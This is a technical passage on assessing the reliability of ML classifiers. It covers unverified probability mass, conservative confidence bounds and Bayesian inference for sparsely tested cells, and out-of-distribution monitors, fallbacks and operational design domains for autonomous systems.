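### When counting as failure is not conservative

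Setting w to 1 is conservative only about λ_U. The failure estimate can still be too low if the assessor underestimates u or overestimates how well the classifier performs in the verified cells.

If the invented classifier's true unverified mass were 3% instead of 1%, its pmi could be as high as 0.032, compared with the reported 0.0120. An assessor can underestimate the unverified mass by treating every evaluated cell as verified. When cells are ranked by a smoothed density, the top 99% can include many empty ones whose labels come from the vote. At least 100,000 of the 170,000 evaluated MNIST cells were empty. Their probability belongs in u unless the assessor has independent evidence for the labels.

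Probability assigned outside the input space can have the same effect. Without rescaling, the Siemens density places at least 2.5% of its weight there. Adding up the weights of the unevaluated cells omits this amount. Subtracting the weight of the verified cells from 1 includes it in u, so the reported figure is at least 0.025. That is too high, since no Siemens input can fall outside the square, but the error is conservative and rescaling would correct it.

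The two-dimensional experiments show that a small allowance can leave the test error outside the interval. With 1% of the probability counted as failure, the upper end is 0.0148 for the Siemens data and 0.0182 for the sparse synthetic data, below the test errors of 0.0180 and 0.0800. Only the dense dataset's test error, 0.0079, falls inside its interval, which has an upper end of 0.0152. If the test errors are accurate and represent the OP, either more than 1% of the probability was unverified or the failure rates in the supposedly verified cells were too low.

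λ_V and u are both estimates, so both have sampling error. An assessor who wants a limit with 95% confidence can calculate a 97.5% upper limit for each and put both into the formula. The chance that at least one of them is too low is then at most 5%.

Wrong labels in verified cells are harder to notice. If a person mislabels a data point and the classifier makes the same mistake throughout the cell, the measured failure rate is 0 and the true rate is 1. A similar error occurs when the true border between classes crosses a cell that has only one data point. More tests in the cell would only increase confidence in the wrong failure rate.

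If cells with wrong labels held 0.5% of the verified probability, the true pmi of the invented classifier could reach 0.0169, about 41% above the reported limit. The assessor can allow for wrong labels by having a second person relabel a random sample of the verified cells, chosen in proportion to their weights. The assessor can then multiply an upper limit on the share of wrong labels by 1 − u, add the result to the unverified mass, and count the total as failure.

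## Confidence bounds and prior beliefs for cells with few or no tests

Many cells have only a few tests, all of them passed. Three passes are weak evidence that a cell is reliable, but assigning the cell a default failure rate would discard that evidence. An assessor can instead use a confidence bound, which is the highest failure rate still plausible given the tests, or a Bayesian calculation, which combines the test results with the assessor's prior belief. For a cell with no tests, the bound is 1 (certain failure) and the Bayesian calculation returns the prior belief unchanged.

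### A bound for tests spread over several classes

The bound comes from the nuclear industry, where protection software must shut down a reactor after an incident. At the Sizewell B power station, engineers ran 5,000 simulated incidents to support a claim that the software fails at most once in 1,000 demands. If N tests follow the operational profile and all pass, the upper bound on the probability of failure per demand at confidence 1 − α is about ln(1/α)/N. Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, work out what an assessor can claim when the tests do not follow the profile.

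They divide demands into classes, such as different kinds of incident. Let p_i be the operational probability of class i, n_i the number of tests it passed and q_i its unknown failure rate. (For cells, p_i is Op_i and q_i is λ_i.) The probability that all tests pass is the product of (1 − q_i)^(n_i) over the classes. A set of failure rates remains plausible if this probability is at least α. Since (1 − q)^n is never greater than e^(−nq), every plausible set also satisfies

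Σ n_i q_i ≤ ln(1/α)

The bound is the largest value of Σ p_i q_i under this condition, with every q_i between 0 and 1. Replacing the exact condition with the simpler one can only raise the bound.

The right-hand side is a limit of about 3.0 at 95% confidence. Raising q_i from 0 to 1 uses n_i of this limit and adds p_i to the failure probability. The worst case is therefore found by starting with the class that has the fewest tests per unit of probability, raising its failure rate as far as the limit allows, up to 1, and then moving to the class with the next fewest until the limit is reached.

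An untested class uses none of the allowance, so its failure rate always goes to 1. If untested classes hold a probability of u, and N tests cover the other classes in proportion to use, the bound is

u + (1 − u) ln(1/α)/N

This is the upper end of the previous section's interval, with a confidence bound in place of λ_V. The default w = 1 follows from the method, so the assessor does not have to choose it separately.

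### What a few missing tests do to the bound

Bishop and Povyakalo illustrate the method with 3,000 failure-free tests divided among five classes in exact proportion to the class probabilities, which are 0.078, 0.180, 0.002, 0.240 and 0.500. The third class therefore gets only six tests. In the next table, the number of tests on the third class is reduced while the other classes stay the same. The first row is the published example, and the other rows use the same equations. All bounds are in failures per 1,000 demands at 95% confidence.

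| Tests on the third class | Bound from the allowance | Bound from the exact condition | Simplified formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | Undefined |

Dropping six of the 3,000 tests triples the bound, although the class accounts for only one demand in 500. The allowance overstates the bound in the middle rows because it permits a failure rate of 1 for a class with one passed test, which the exact condition rules out. The allowance and the exact condition give the same bound when the class has no tests.

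The last column uses a shortcut, max(p_i/n_i) ln(1/α), which assigns the whole allowance to one class. Bishop and Povyakalo show that this is valid if the worst class has at least ln(1/α) tests, or three at 95% confidence and five at 99%. The shortcut gives far too high a bound if that class has one test, and it divides by zero if the class has none. When some classes are untested, an assessor can apply the shortcut only to the tested classes and then add the total probability of the untested classes to the result.

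Reweighting the results doesn't solve the problem either. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) proposes reweighting when existing test cases don't follow the profile, using each class's share of the tests and modelled probability. A class without tests has no results to reweight. And if every test passed, the reweighted failure rate is zero no matter how few tests a class had.

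### Extra tests as protection against a wrong profile

The bound can rise even more if a rare class turns out to be common. Bishop and Povyakalo raise the third class's probability by 0.1, to 0.102, and lower the fifth's by the same amount. The exact bound rises about fortyfold, from 1.0 to 40.1 per thousand, and the shortcut gives 50.9. The shortcut scales with the ratio of the new probability to the class's share of the tests. That ratio is 51, so the shortcut's bound is the same as if only 59 of the 3,000 tests had been relevant.

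They compare this with an older formula by Ehrenberger, ln(1/α) Σ p_i²/n_i, and report that it gives 2.07 per thousand. The formula as printed gives 6.0, which is still far below 40.1.

Assessors can protect the bound by adding tests in advance. If a class's probability might be higher by Δp, the class needs NΔp extra tests, or 300 in the example. With 306 tests on the third class, the same shift leaves the bound at about 1.0 per thousand. The worst shift of that size is then into the first class, which raises the bound by a factor of 2.3, to 2.279 per thousand by the formula (the published table has 2.2279). Adding 300 tests to each of the five classes increases the original total by half and preserves the bound for any increase of up to 0.1.

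Very rare classes need fewer tests. Bishop and Povyakalo calculate that guaranteeing at least five tests for each of 50 rare classes would take at most 250 extra tests, compared with the 4,600 needed to support the basic claim of one failure in 1,000 at 99% confidence. Five tests out of 4,600 are enough for a class only if its probability is below about 0.1%, so the assessor still needs an upper limit on each class's probability.

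*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), which assesses systems made of several language-model agents, uses the imprecise Dirichlet model to derive limits on the probability of each type of task from usage logs. This model considers every prior profile with the same total weight s, which is equivalent to s imaginary log entries. If a type of task never appears among M logged demands, its expected probability is between 0 and s/(M + s). With s = 1 and M = 10,000, the upper limit is about 0.01%.

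That may be reasonable for a few broad types of task, but it would be a poor choice for fine cells because the same limit applies to all unseen types together. In the earlier example with 150 singletons among 10,000 inputs, the Good–Turing estimate for the empty cells was 1.5%, which is 150 times higher.

### Why the bound does not carry over directly to machine learning

Bishop and Povyakalo note that their method also works for equivalence classes in a program's input space. Cells seem to be an example of such classes, but several conditions that hold for reactor protection do not hold for machine-learning cells.

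Someone testing reactor protection software knows the right response, because every simulated incident should trip the reactor. In an empty cell, nobody knows the correct label, and the classifier's majority vote cannot replace it, so n_i in the bound stays zero even if the assessor runs the classifier there 1,000 times.

The tests must also be independent. A protection system is normally reset after each trip, so every test starts from the same state, whereas camera frames from one drive largely repeat each other.

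The number of cells is also a problem. Five tests in every cell of the Siemens grid would come to 312,500 tests. Running them would take little computing, but the assessor would need a correct label for each of the 62,500 cells. A full grid over MNIST images would have too many cells to test each one even once.

Finally, the bound requires that no test fails. When protection software fails a test, engineers correct it and restart the testing. The Siemens classifier's test error was 1.8%, so it would fail about 54 of 3,000 tests. Retraining it could change its answers anywhere in the square, which would make the earlier passes unreliable as evidence.

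An assessor can avoid having too many classes by treating all unverified inputs as a single class. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) uses a similar division for ordinary programs. It assumes that symbolic reasoning proves a program correct everywhere except in a residual region, so only that region's probability and failure rate matter.

The first section's invented classifier, with u = 0.01, meets its target if it fails on no more than about 5% of unverified inputs. If people labelled 58 randomly chosen operational inputs from outside the verified cells and the classifier got them all right, the assessor could claim with 95% confidence that it meets the target, taking λ_V and u as known. Collecting those 58 would take about 5,800 operational inputs, but only the 58 would need labels. The sample must match the proportions in which unverified inputs occur in use, because a sample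 from the cells that are easiest to label would provide little evidence about the rest.

### A uniform prior amounts to w = 0.5

In a Bayesian calculation, the assessor starts with a prior distribution over a cell's failure rate and updates it with test results. Without results, the posterior is the same as the prior. A uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely, has a mean of 0.5, so an untested cell adds half of its operational probability to the expected pmi. The Jeffreys prior, a common alternative, has the same mean. After n passed tests, the uniform prior gives an expected failure rate of 1/(n + 2), or one-third after a single pass.

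Independent uniform priors on many cells together imply a precise belief about the cells' average failure rate, even though each prior looks neutral on its own. Suppose the unverified mass consists of 1,000 equally probable, untested cells. Under these priors, their average failure rate has a 95% chance of lying between about 0.48 and 0.52. This precision comes entirely from assuming independence. If the cells all tended to fail together, the average could be almost anything.

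The expected pmi also depends on how finely the assessor divides the input space. If a classifier passes 10,000 tests and the assessor treats the whole space as one cell, the expected pmi is about 0.0001. On the Siemens grid with an even profile, the same 10,000 passes would leave most cells empty, and the expected pmi would be about 0.47.

### How CUBICS treats situations with little data

Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, apply this kind of prior to driving situations, such as fog at dawn or rain at night. For each situation, they count how often an object detector finds an object (r) or misses it (s), and calculate

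expected detection rate = (r + aW)/(r + s + W)

Here a is a base rate, the detection rate assumed before seeing any data, and W is the weight of that assumption. They use a = 0.5 and W = 2, equivalent to a uniform prior. They report the prior's share of the total weight, W/(r + s + W), as the uncertainty. The table shows three of their situations and adds a fourth with no data.

| Object and situation | Observations | Detected | Expected detection rate | Uncertainty |
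|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person, clear day | 4,242 | 2,758 | 0.650 | 0.0005 |
| Person, fog at dawn or dusk | 22 | 5 | 0.250 | 0.083 |
| Truck, foggy night | 1 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.667 |
| Any object, no data | 0 | 0 | 0.500 | 1 |

Changing the base rate from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the expected detection rate for people in fog from 0.217 to 0.283, but hardly affects the clear-day figure. Without data, the expected rate would equal the base rate, so the same change would raise it from 0.1 to 0.9.

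Under this rule, an untested situation gets a higher expected detection rate than one where the detector did badly. If nobody had collected the 22 observations in fog, the expected rate there would be 0.5 instead of 0.25. An assessor who reports only the expected rate therefore has an incentive to leave difficult situations untested. Any default failure rate below the true one creates the same incentive. Reporting the uncertainty as well makes missing tests harder to hide. The overall detection rate for people is 0.653 whether or not the calculation separates the situations, but separating them raises the reported uncertainty about 21-fold.

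Herd and colleagues also tested the effect of assigning observations to the wrong situation. Moving even a small share of clear-day results into the fog category visibly raised the expected detection rate for fog, so a few mislabelled frames can make a nearly untested cell look safer.

Herd and colleagues acknowledge that the number of situations multiplies with each added condition, so the prior determines the result in many of them. Their overall figure also assumes that the list of situations is complete.

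### Conservative Bayesian inference

An assessor may be able to defend only a single statement about the failure rate, rather than a full prior. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) gives the example of being 80% confident that the rate is below one in 1,000. Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement. When failures are rare, the choice of prior can determine the result, and a prior chosen for convenience can make the result dangerously optimistic.

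Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) uses whichever of these priors gives the most pessimistic answer. Zhao and colleagues recommended it for neural networks in their 2020 safety framework and traced it to *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011). The assessor can start from a confidence statement like the one above, a limit on the expected failure rate, some confidence that the system never fails, or a minimum probability that it would pass a given number of tests.

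As an illustration, suppose an assessor is 90% confident that the classifier fails on at most 2% of unverified inputs. With no tests, the worst prior that fits this belief puts 90% of the probability on a failure rate of exactly 0.02 and the other 10% on a rate of 1. The expected rate is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.118

The assessor could therefore use w = 0.118 instead of 1 for the expected pmi. Most of this value comes from the 10% doubt, so a more ambitious belief about the failure rate would lower w only slightly. Even 90% confidence that the classifier never fails on these inputs would give w = 0.1.

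A few labelled tests quickly reduce the worst-case expected rate, because a classifier that always fails cannot pass any of them. If the assessor draws unverified inputs at random and the classifier gets the first one right, this rate falls from 0.118 to 0.046. After ten passes, it is 0.024.

For claims of the form "the failure rate is at most b", Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, derive the lowest confidence that the evidence supports. Let a be the prior confidence that the rate is at most ε, where ε is smaller than b. After n tests without failure, the worst-case confidence is

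a(1 − ε)^n / [a(1 − ε)^n + (1 − a)(1 − b)^n]

With n = 0, this equals a. In the same illustration, the assessor would need 25 passed tests to be 95% confident that the classifier fails on at most 5% of unverified inputs. An ordinary confidence bound, which uses no prior belief, would require 59. But an assessor who started with only 50% confidence in the 2% limit would need 95.

The worst prior for one question is generally not the worst for another, and *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) warns that reusing a prior across questions makes the result too optimistic. After ten passes, for example, the prior that minimises confidence in the 5% limit gives an expected failure rate of 0.022, but the worst case is 0.024. Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, derives separate results for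 the probability that software will run without failure in the future.

### Where the prior belief limits the claim

Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the prior on formal verification. In their one-dimensional example, a tool proves that the classifier's answer does not change within certain regions around the data points. They set ε to the share of the input space outside these regions, assuming the OP is uniform. Their prior confidence that the failure rate is at most ε reflects the possibility that the tool is wrong or that the inputs in a region do not all have the same correct label.

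This turns the unverified mass into a prior belief and brings back the floor at u. Suppose ε is 0.01 and the assessor wants to claim a pmi below 0.001. The prior belief allows any failure rate up to 0.01, so it is compatible with a prior distribution that lies entirely above 0.001. The worst-case confidence in the claim is therefore zero, however many tests the classifier passes. An ordinary accuracy test with 3,000 passes would support the claim at 95% confidence, so CBI is more demanding in this case. To benefit from the tests, the assessor would have to defend a further belief, such as some confidence that the rate is already well below 0.001.

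Confidence also depends on how detailed the test records are. Salako and Muhammad consider a safety monitor that can raise a false alarm or miss a danger. Whether the log distinguishes the two makes no difference until a failure occurs, but it can matter greatly after that. If the prior belief limits only the total failure rate, it allows for the possibility that a good monitor practically never raises false alarms. A single recorded false alarm then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no number of later successes restores it. If the log records a failure without its type, confidence appears able to recover under the same prior belief.

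The assessor therefore reaches a more optimistic conclusion from the less detailed log, even when using a conservative method. Logs that record failures but not the cells where they happened could cause the same problem. Salako and Muhammad cite a comparison by Popov in which applying CBI to a whole vehicle was not always conservative compared with an analysis that separated its operating modes.

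If the assessor is not certain that successive outcomes are independent, worst-case confidence first rises with the number of passes but eventually falls towards zero. A long run without failure could mean that the classifier is reliable or that conditions stayed easy.

### Counting doubt about the estimate as failure

*Failure On Demand Analysis in the Case of Score Based Binary Classifiers* (Günther and Liggesmeyer, 2023) uses the same arithmetic as the 0.118 example, but without a prior belief. The classifiers it covers calculate a score for each input and assign the input to one of two classes by the sign of the score. If the scores of one class follow a normal distribution, their mean and standard deviation determine how often a score falls on the wrong side of zero.

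Both parameters are estimates, so Günther and Liggesmeyer set a pessimistic limit on each, with error probabilities γ and η. The failure bound is

(1 − γ)(1 − η) F + [1 − (1 − γ)(1 − η)]

where F is the failure rate at the two limits. The second term is the probability that at least one limit is wrong, and the formula counts all of it as failure. Smaller values of γ and η reduce this term but loosen the limits and increase F, so the method searches for the values that give the lowest total.

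In a simulation with 150 test points, the observed error rate was 0.060 and the bound was 0.1225. With 300 points, the error rate was 0.0533 and the bound was 0.0790. If the data cannot show, at the chosen confidence level, that the average score is on the correct side of zero, the algorithm returns a failure rate of 1, meaning certain failure. The bound is not strictly guaranteed, because the calculation uses observed values in place of an unknown expectation, but it was too low in about 0.0006% of simulated cases.

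The method needs far fewer tests than there are cells because it uses a normal curve to extend the results to untested inputs. This assumes that unobserved inputs behave like observed ones. The assumption failed in a breast-cancer example, where the scores of benign samples were not normally distributed. The bound for those samples was 0.075, compared with an observed error rate of 0.045, and Günther and Liggesmeyer warn that it is unreliable even though it looks plausible. The bound could also be unreliable for empty cells, because a mean and standard deviation estimated from other cells would not show whether the classifier gave the empty cells unusual scores.

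## Inputs outside the operational design domain

Some inputs come from conditions the classifier wasn't designed for, such as thick fog or roads in another country. They are part of the unverified mass, so an assessor who counts all of that mass as failure has already allowed for them. But a system can detect some of these inputs and avoid acting on the classifier's answer. To count this in the system's favour, the assessor has to separate them from the other unverified inputs.

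### Outside the domain, outside the training data, or only in an empty cell

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car built for the European market. A Chinese traffic sign is outside the detector's ODD. A rare European sign is inside the ODD, but the detector may not have learned it if only a few training images show it. In that case, the sign is effectively outside the training distribution.

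An input can also be inside both and still land in an empty cell. Suppose the training set has thousands of photographs of stop signs, but none with the same angle, distance and light as the next one the camera takes. On a fine grid, no data point shares the new photograph's cell, even though the photograph is ordinary and the detector will probably read it correctly.

More labelled data would help with the rare sign and the empty cell. For the Chinese sign, the manufacturer would have to redesign the detector, keep the car off Chinese roads, or make the car recognise where it is.

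Hodge and colleagues use the term "out-of-distribution" (OOD) for the Chinese sign, the rare sign, and signs that the detector failed to learn because of its training settings. In a cell-based model, cells containing this last kind of sign need not be unverified, because the assessor can measure their high failure rate if labelled images of the signs exist.

An input can also look ordinary and still be outside the ODD. *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) describes the ODD of a self-parking car by measurable conditions, including light in lux, rain in centimetres per hour, visibility in fog, and speed. If such an ODD allowed only low speeds, a sharp photograph taken at 70 km/h would be outside it, while the same photograph taken at 20 km/h would be inside. A speedometer reading would distinguish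 the two cases, but no analysis of the image could.

### When no label is correct

pmi is the probability of a wrong label, so it is defined only for inputs that have a right one. Dong and colleagues assume that every cell does. Whether this holds outside the ODD depends on how the input differs from the data.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu et al., 2025) distinguishes covariate shift from semantic shift. A covariate shift changes the input but not its label. A stop sign in fog is still a stop sign, so pmi is well defined even if the ODD excludes fog. A semantic shift introduces a class the classifier was not trained to recognize. If a classifier trained on cats and dogs receives a picture of an airplane, neither of its possible outputs is correct, and the indicator I(x) in the definition of λ has no obvious value.

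The assessor needs a convention for scoring responses to inputs outside the operational design domain. One option is to count every answer as a failure. Another is to treat declining to answer as the correct response. A third is to judge the answer by its consequences. For example, a traffic light that has lost power is neither red nor green, but a car that classifies it as red will stop, while one that classifies it as green will drive on.

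The reported λ can depend on which answers count as failures. Suppose 0.2% of inputs show unlit traffic lights and the classifier labels three-quarters of them red. Counting every answer as a failure adds 0.002 to λ, but counting only the dangerous answers, those other than red, adds 0.0005.

### A pmi for the domain and a pmi for all use

Let λ_in be the probability that the classifier mislabels an input, given that the input is inside the ODD. Safety claims usually take this conditional form. Hodge and colleagues note that such claims depend on the defined ODD and that nobody can assume they hold outside it. How often the classifier will fail in use depends not only on λ_in but also on how often the system leaves its ODD.

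A developer can lower λ_in without changing the classifier by narrowing the ODD. According to Hodge and colleagues, safety engineers who find poorly covered areas currently respond by refining the requirements or reducing the scope of the ODD. For example, if a classifier fails on 5% of images taken in fog and 0.1% of all others, and 2% of images show fog, its pmi over all images is 0.00198. If the developer removes fog from the ODD, λ_in is 0.001, about half as much. This reduces failures in operation only if something stops the system from operating in fog. Otherwise, the classifier still receives images taken in fog and fails as often as before.

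How often a system leaves its ODD also depends on its users. Hodge and colleagues mention a car designed for American roads that someone imports to the UK. The average rate across all the cars sold might hardly change, but this owner would drive outside the ODD on every trip.

At the other extreme, a fully self-driving car with no restrictions has the whole world as its ODD. No input can fall outside it, so λ_in has to cover every input.

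### Adding a run-time monitor to the sum

A run-time monitor checks the inputs or the operating conditions while the system is in use, and can reject an input before the system acts on the classifier's answer. Let π be the share of operational inputs from outside the ODD, d the fraction of these that the monitor detects, and h the probability that an undetected one causes a failure. If every detected input is handled safely and the monitor raises no false alarms, the total failure probability is

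(1 − π) λ_in + π (1 − d) h

For example, if π = 0.01, d = 0.95, h = 1 and λ_in = 0.001, inputs inside the ODD contribute 0.00099 and undetected inputs from outside contribute 0.0005, for a total of 0.00149. The table shows how the total changes with π and d, in failures per 1,000 inputs.

| Share outside the ODD (π) | No monitor | d = 0.5 | d = 0.95 | d = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 2.0 | 1.5 | 1.05 | 1.01 |
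| 1% | 11.0 | 6.0 | 1.49 | 1.09 |
| 5% | 51.0 | 26.0 | 3.45 | 1.45 |

When only 0.1% of inputs come from outside the operational design domain (ODD), a mediocre monitor is nearly as good as an excellent one. When 5% do, most of the remaining failures come from outside the ODD even if the monitor detects 95% of those inputs.

To find out how good the monitor has to be, the assessor can set the total to a target T and solve for d:

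d ≥ 1 − [T − (1 − π) λ_in]/(π h)

If the target is 0.001, π = 0.01 and h = 1, a classifier with λ_in = 0.0005 needs a monitor that detects about 95% of outside inputs. If λ_in is 0.001, the monitor has to detect 99.9%, because failures inside the ODD use up almost the whole target.

λ_in still includes the unverified cells inside the ODD. Suppose that these hold 1% of the in-ODD probability, that the assessor gives them a default rate of 0.1, and that λ_V is 0.0005. λ_in is then 0.001495. With π = 0.01, d = 0.95 and h = 1, the total is 0.00198, of which verified cells contribute 0.00049, unverified cells inside the ODD 0.00099, and undetected inputs from outside 0.0005. In this case, labelling empty cells could reduce the total more than a perfect monitor would.

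Setting h to 1 is cautious. Hodge and colleagues note that an OOD input is not necessarily unsafe, and Rainey and colleagues conclude that data can be "in-task" for a classifier without being in the distribution it was trained on. But h applies only to inputs that the monitor misses, and these may be unusually difficult or easy. Hodge and colleagues distinguish monitors that are part of the classifier from separate ones wrapped around it. A built-in monitor uses the classifier's internal signals, so an image that misleads the classifier may well mislead the monitor too. Failures would then be common among the inputs it misses. But a monitor may also miss light fog because the images still look normal, and the classifier may classify most of them correctly. An assessor who wants an h below 1 should therefore measure it on missed inputs, not on all inputs from outside the operational design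 domain.

π is often easier to estimate, because it requires no labels. If the ODD consists of limits on rain, light and speed, the assessor can count how often operating records exceed them. The records must include the trips on which the system left its ODD, however, and trials that take place only in approved conditions will show a π of zero. Hodge and colleagues list estimating how often a system will depart from its design conditions among the open challenges.

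The boundary must also be unambiguous. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance use decision trees to refine the boundary from simulated drives. One of their printed rules puts speeds above 43.79 km/h outside the ODD under certain light, fog and sun conditions. Another puts speeds above 56.64 km/h inside it under the same conditions if the rain is light enough. A car driving at 60 km/h in such light rain under those conditions satisfies both rules. An assessor would have to resolve the conflict before estimating π, since every such trip could be counted as inside or outside the ODD.

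### What false alarms and fallbacks cost

A monitor also rejects some inputs from inside the ODD. Let f be the fraction of in-ODD inputs that it rejects. The total share of rejected inputs is then

(1 − π) f + π d

With π = 0.01, d = 0.95 and f = 0.05, the monitor rejects 5.9% of all inputs, and about five in six of its alarms are false. For a camera that takes ten images per second, the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Such a system would have to combine several images before reacting, and the assessor would have to measure d and f for the combined decision.

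Rejecting an input prevents a failure only if the system has something safer to do. In the self-parking system that Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance study, the driver has already left the car. The main safety requirement is that the car must not hit a pedestrian while moving, so braking to a halt is a natural fallback. But a car that stops in a motorway lane may be in more danger than one that keeps driving, relying on a doubtful classification.

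If the fallback itself fails with probability g, the total becomes

(1 − π)[(1 − f) λ_in + f g] + π[(1 − d) h + d g]

This assumes that false alarms are unrelated to the classifier's errors. If the monitor tends to reject the in-ODD inputs that the classifier would have mislabelled, the true total is lower. The next table uses the values from the example, with h = 1 and λ_in = 0.001. Without a monitor, the total would be 11.0 failures per 1,000 inputs.

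| Failure probability of the fallback (g) | Failures per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 7.3 |
| 1 | 60.4 |

When the fallback is perfect, rejecting inputs reduces availability but causes no failures. The monitor makes the system more than five times as likely to fail if the fallback never works, mostly because the monitor rejects inputs that the classifier would have labelled correctly. In this example, the monitor is worth having only if the fallback fails less than about 16% of the time.

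A person can serve as the fallback only if they know they are needed. In *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, Ganesh Pai analyses a system that warns an aircraft's crew when the aircraft taxis towards a No Entry sign. Pai sets the same limit, 0.001 per flight hour, for a malfunctioning alert and for the loss of the alert without the crew's knowledge. A monitor that switched the detector off without telling the crew would therefore replace one kind of failure with another that is just as serious. If the monitor told the crew, they could rely on their own lookout, which is the main protection in any case.

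### Why the cells cannot do the monitor's work

The partition seems to offer a ready-made monitor, which would reject every input outside the verified cells. This could work well on a small two-dimensional grid. For example, if the assessor had verified the 500 most probable cells under the concentrated profile from the first section, the monitor would reject only about 1% of inputs.

For raw images, it would reject nearly every input, because most new photographs fall in empty cells whether they come from inside or outside the ODD. In the notation above, d and f would both be close to 1.

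In a compressed space, an input from outside the operational design domain can fall in a verified cell. The encoder used for MNIST turns any 784-pixel image into eight numbers, whether it shows a digit or a shoe. There are far more possible images than positions in the compressed space, so very different images can share a position. If the shoe lands in a cell that the assessor has verified for the digit 7, the reliability model assigns it the low failure rate measured on sevens. The shoe does not add to u, because u counts only unverified cells.

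This overlap between familiar and alien images is sometimes called aliasing. *Enclosing Prototypical Variational Autoencoder for Explainable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) addresses it with a second check. The network confines familiar inputs to a limited region of the compressed space, then uses reconstruction error to find OOD inputs that still land there. To calculate the error, it decodes the compressed position and compares the result with the original input. A decoder trained on digits will probably turn the shoe's position into something like a digit, so the difference will be large. The check works because it uses the original pixels, which the cell's position does not preserve. Hodge and colleagues report that reconstruction error is less accurate for inputs near the edge of the distribution, though combining it with a distance in the compressed space helps.

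The assessor might also reject inputs where the estimated OP density is low. *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) cites earlier findings that density models often assign higher likelihoods to OOD inputs than to familiar ones. But it also reports that a well-trained model of the density in a network's internal feature space matched the best existing detectors, and it proves that ranking inputs by density is optimal if OOD inputs are spread uniformly over the space.

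Inputs from outside an ODD are unlikely to be spread evenly. Images taken in light fog, for instance, cluster near images of the same streets in clear weather. Inputs that are evenly spread in one representation can also be bunched together in another. A density that is accurate enough to weight the cells may therefore be a poor monitor, so the assessor would have to test it on actual examples from outside the ODD.

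### How well current detectors separate the two groups

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as its AUROC, the probability that it ranks a random OOD input as more unusual than a random familiar one, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. Li and colleagues trained a small image network, ResNet-18, on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10. They then tried to detect pictures of dogs by measuring how far the network's internal features for them were from its features for the training classes. The AUROC was 0.537. Training had only required the network to tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart, so it had not learned the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

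This is a deliberately hard test, but larger networks trained on ImageNet-1k, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, had related problems. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the networks' internal features for images labelled as familiar or OOD. No real monitor has these labels, yet even this classifier could not clearly separate the two groups on the harder datasets. They conclude that any detector using these features will make some errors. The test shows this only for linear detectors, and a more flexible one might do better.

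Keeping only the feature directions most useful for detecting a known kind of OOD input raised the AUROC of a standard distance-based detector by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one of the networks, the directions that worked best for one OOD dataset made detection worse on others. Tuning a monitor to recognise snow might therefore make it worse at recognising dust.

Other detectors use the classifier's output scores instead of its internal features. According to *CORE* (2026), these detectors cannot detect an OOD image that produces confident scores, because the final layer calculates the scores from only part of the information in the features. The same paper finds that feature-based detectors differ most in performance between convolutional networks and transformers, two common designs for image classifiers. A developer who replaces one with the other would have to measure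 d again.

The formula needs a detection rate, so AUROC must first be converted to one, and the conversion depends on how the detector's scores are distributed. The table assumes that the scores follow normal distributions with the same spread for familiar and OOD inputs. The last column gives the failure total from the first formula, with π = 0.01, h = 1, λ_in = 0.001 and the detection rate at 5% false alarms.

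| AUROC | Detected at 5% false alarms | Detected at 1% false alarms | Failures per 1,000 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.537 | 7% | 1% | 10.3 |
| 0.90 | 57% | 30% | 5.3 |
| 0.95 | 75% | 50% | 3.5 |
| 0.99 | 95% | 83% | 1.5 |

Under these assumptions, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.95 that rejects one familiar input in twenty would still miss a quarter of OOD inputs. In the worked example, d = 0.95 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.99.

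Detection can be much better when the outside classes can be named in advance. Hodge and colleagues cite work in which CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, was over 90% accurate at identifying OOD images that closely resembled familiar ones, given only the names of the outside classes. This might help a European car recognise Chinese signs, but it doesn't help with objects that nobody has anticipated, because their names can't be supplied.

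### Standards, system targets and unknown scenarios

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise even though no component has broken, such as when a detector misses a pedestrian in low sun. It sorts scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. The developer must show that the remaining risk from hazardous scenarios is acceptably low, including those nobody has identified yet.

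An unknown scenario can be inside the ODD. A pedestrian carrying a large mirror may be one example, whereas fog may be a known condition that the ODD excludes. Failures in the mirror scenario count toward λ_in, and a monitor that only checks the weather will not prevent them.

Outside the ODD, unknown scenarios can account for most of the risk even if they are rare. Suppose that known exits make up 0.9% of inputs and the monitor detects 99% of them, while unknown exits make up 0.1% of inputs and the monitor detects 30% of those. The monitor then detects 92% of all exits, but nearly nine-tenths of the exits it misses are unknown ones. If the developer measured d only on the exits they had listed, they would get 99%, and their estimate of the number of missed exits would be about an eighth of the true number.

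Hodge and colleagues recommend writing measurable requirements for the detector at the specification stage, such as a maximum false-alarm rate at a given detection rate. A developer who has a target for the whole system can use the formula above to calculate the numbers.

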